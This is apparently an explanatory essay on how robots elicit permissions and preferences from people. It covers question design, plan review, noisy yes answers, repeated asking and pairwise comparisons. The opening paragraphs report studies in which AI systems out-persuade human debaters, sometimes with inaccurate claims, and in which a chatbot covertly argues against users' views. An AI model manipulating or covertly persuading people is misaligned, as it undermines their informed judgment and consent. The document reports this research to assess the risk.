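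AI systems can change people's minds when they try to. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four experiments with 6,923 people. AI systems moved political attitudes 4.6 percentage points further than elite competitive debaters did. When the task was to persuade people to give away part of a £1 bonus, professional fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6p and an AI raised it by 21.3p. Across the experiments on attitudes, persuaders who made more factual claims changed more minds. Inaccurate claims were about as effective as accurate ones, and people could barely tell them apart.

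The AI was instructed to persuade, and the outcomes measured were political opinions and donations, so the figures don't show how far an ordinary question would sway someone. The effect on attitudes faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months, but that helps little if the robot acts on a permission within seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to messages as short and slow as a person's, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Short, fixed questions should therefore limit a system's influence, though the debaters were persuasive too.

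Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) provide evidence on the other side in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use. For some of them, it covertly argued against their view on a universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, these participants' attitudes had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved other participants' attitudes by 0.36.

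The effect seems to be small mainly because the covert chatbot never mentioned the subject to 40% of the people who were given it. A system that asks questions can raise the subject itself. In a side experiment closer to that situation, the same researchers paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which presented it favourably to some and gave the rest a balanced view. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations compared with the balanced one, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. This suggests that a slanted questioner would have a modest effect on most people, which could still matter when one wrong yes is enough.

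### Better questions and a look at the whole plan

One remedy is to ask about concrete cases, such as leaving the hall door open while the front door is shut. The evidence that people answer concrete questions more accurately is suggestive at best. In PRISM, people's requests for shorter answers matched their ratings better than their abstract priorities did, but the survey had never asked about length. A concrete answer covers only the case in the question. Saisubramanian and colleagues also note that people may find it hard to approve a single robot action, because it doesn't tell them what the robot will do overall.

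The robot could therefore describe its whole plan, including everything it would change: "I'll go through the hall, and both doors will be open for a minute." This helps with interactions because the owner can see the combination that would let the cat out. There is also evidence that people are willing to correct their answers when someone points out what those answers imply. But the owner has to notice the problem. Zheng and colleagues' participants accepted 52% of faulty recommendations unchanged after an assistant had asked them questions. If the user with the ten carpets missed a bad plan that often, a review would cut the risk from 40% to about 21%. People in that study also overlooked more faults in topics the assistant had already asked about, so they may review a robot's plan less carefully if it asks them questions first.

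Robots can combine different kinds of question so that each makes up for the others' faults. This worked for learning weights from real people in Basu and colleagues' driving study, although the extra questions also gave the car more answers. The evidence on side effects comes from simulations. Saisubramanian and colleagues found that a robot needed the fewest samples when a simulated person watched it and corrected unacceptable actions, but a real person would have to watch constantly. Demonstrations took less supervision but taught the robot nothing about situations the demonstrator never entered.

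*Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) describes a robot that switches between feedback formats, including approval, corrections and demonstrations, according to how much each has taught it and how much effort each takes. This reduces the amount of feedback the robot needs. The method was not designed to catch mistakes in the feedback, since the paper assumes that feedback is "immediate and accurate, when available".

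### Treating a yes as evidence

A robot can also include the chance of a wrong answer in its calculations. Suppose it thinks a feature is equally likely to be free or locked, and the user's answers are wrong 5% of the time. After a yes, the odds that the feature is free are 19 to 1. If acting would gain 1 point when the feature is free and lose 100 when it is locked, as with the cat, the robot needs odds better than 100 to 1, so it should not act on that answer alone. A second independent yes raises the odds to 361 to 1, and the robot can then act. This approach gives up the absolute guarantee, which held only if nobody made mistakes.

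Allowing for errors in people's answers works only if the robot assumes a realistic error rate and the errors are random. Letting people say "I don't know" doesn't help when they are confidently wrong, and no assumed error rate will correct for a user's misunderstanding of what the robot means by "open".

Asking again has the same limit. If mistakes were independent and the robot required two yeses for each carpet, the chance of a wrong permission across all ten would fall from 40% to about 2.5%. Wrong refusals would rise from 5% to nearly 10% for each free feature, which is usually a good trade. But real mistakes are less independent. Boerstler and colleagues' participants almost never changed an answer when asked to confirm it immediately, though most answered at least one choice differently in another session. Asking "Are you sure?" straight after the question will therefore catch accidental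 responses but few other mistakes. Asking on another day, or in different words, should catch more, but a robot waiting for an answer can't always do that.

If the robot asks again only after a refusal, the user is more likely to give permission by mistake. At the same 5% error rate, a user asked up to three times about each of the ten carpets has a 79% chance of wrongly allowing at least one. So a robot should double-check permissions and accept refusals the first time.

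### Comparing whole outcomes instead

Many of these problems come from dividing outcomes into features, so designers might do better to ask people only which of two whole outcomes they prefer. Someone comparing a house with the cat in it and a house without the cat doesn't need to work out how the doors interact. She doesn't need a complete list of features either, provided the description or video shows her what matters. Experimenters have also found less splitting bias and range insensitivity when they inferred weights from judgments of whole outcomes.

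Comparisons also have weaknesses. When people compare options, they favour the most important feature, reward flattery, and are least consistent on close pairs, which are the most informative.

Wu repeated the choice-blindness experiment with AI responses and found another reason for caution. Fifty people chose the better of two responses and then explained their choices. For four of each person's choices, the page asking for an explanation presented the rejected response as the chosen one. People failed to notice 91% of these swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none. One person, who had chosen an account of why Lucifer is called the morning star, praised the rejected response as "specific and accurate" although it got the facts wrong.

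This suggests that many of these preferences were weak, and that asking people to explain or confirm a choice afterwards is a poor way to find mistakes in the record. It doesn't show that the original choices were bad. Participants saw only one response when they explained themselves, and people easily forget which of two unfamiliar paragraphs they preferred. Some of their explanations even described the response they had originally chosen. The 91% is also not an error rate for comparisons, because nobody swaps the answers in ordinary data collection.

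Comparisons are least suited to finding out what a person permits, because preferring one outcome to another doesn't make either acceptable. In one of the formats Anand and Saisubramanian use, a person says which of two actions is safer. If both are unsafe, the person picks one at random, and the robot records it as acceptable. If a user is asked whether she would rather have the robot dirty the carpet or break the vase, she will choose the dirty carpet without having agreed to either. If the robot also offers "do nothing" as an option, she can reject both plans, and if she chooses one, she has permitted that plan as a whole.
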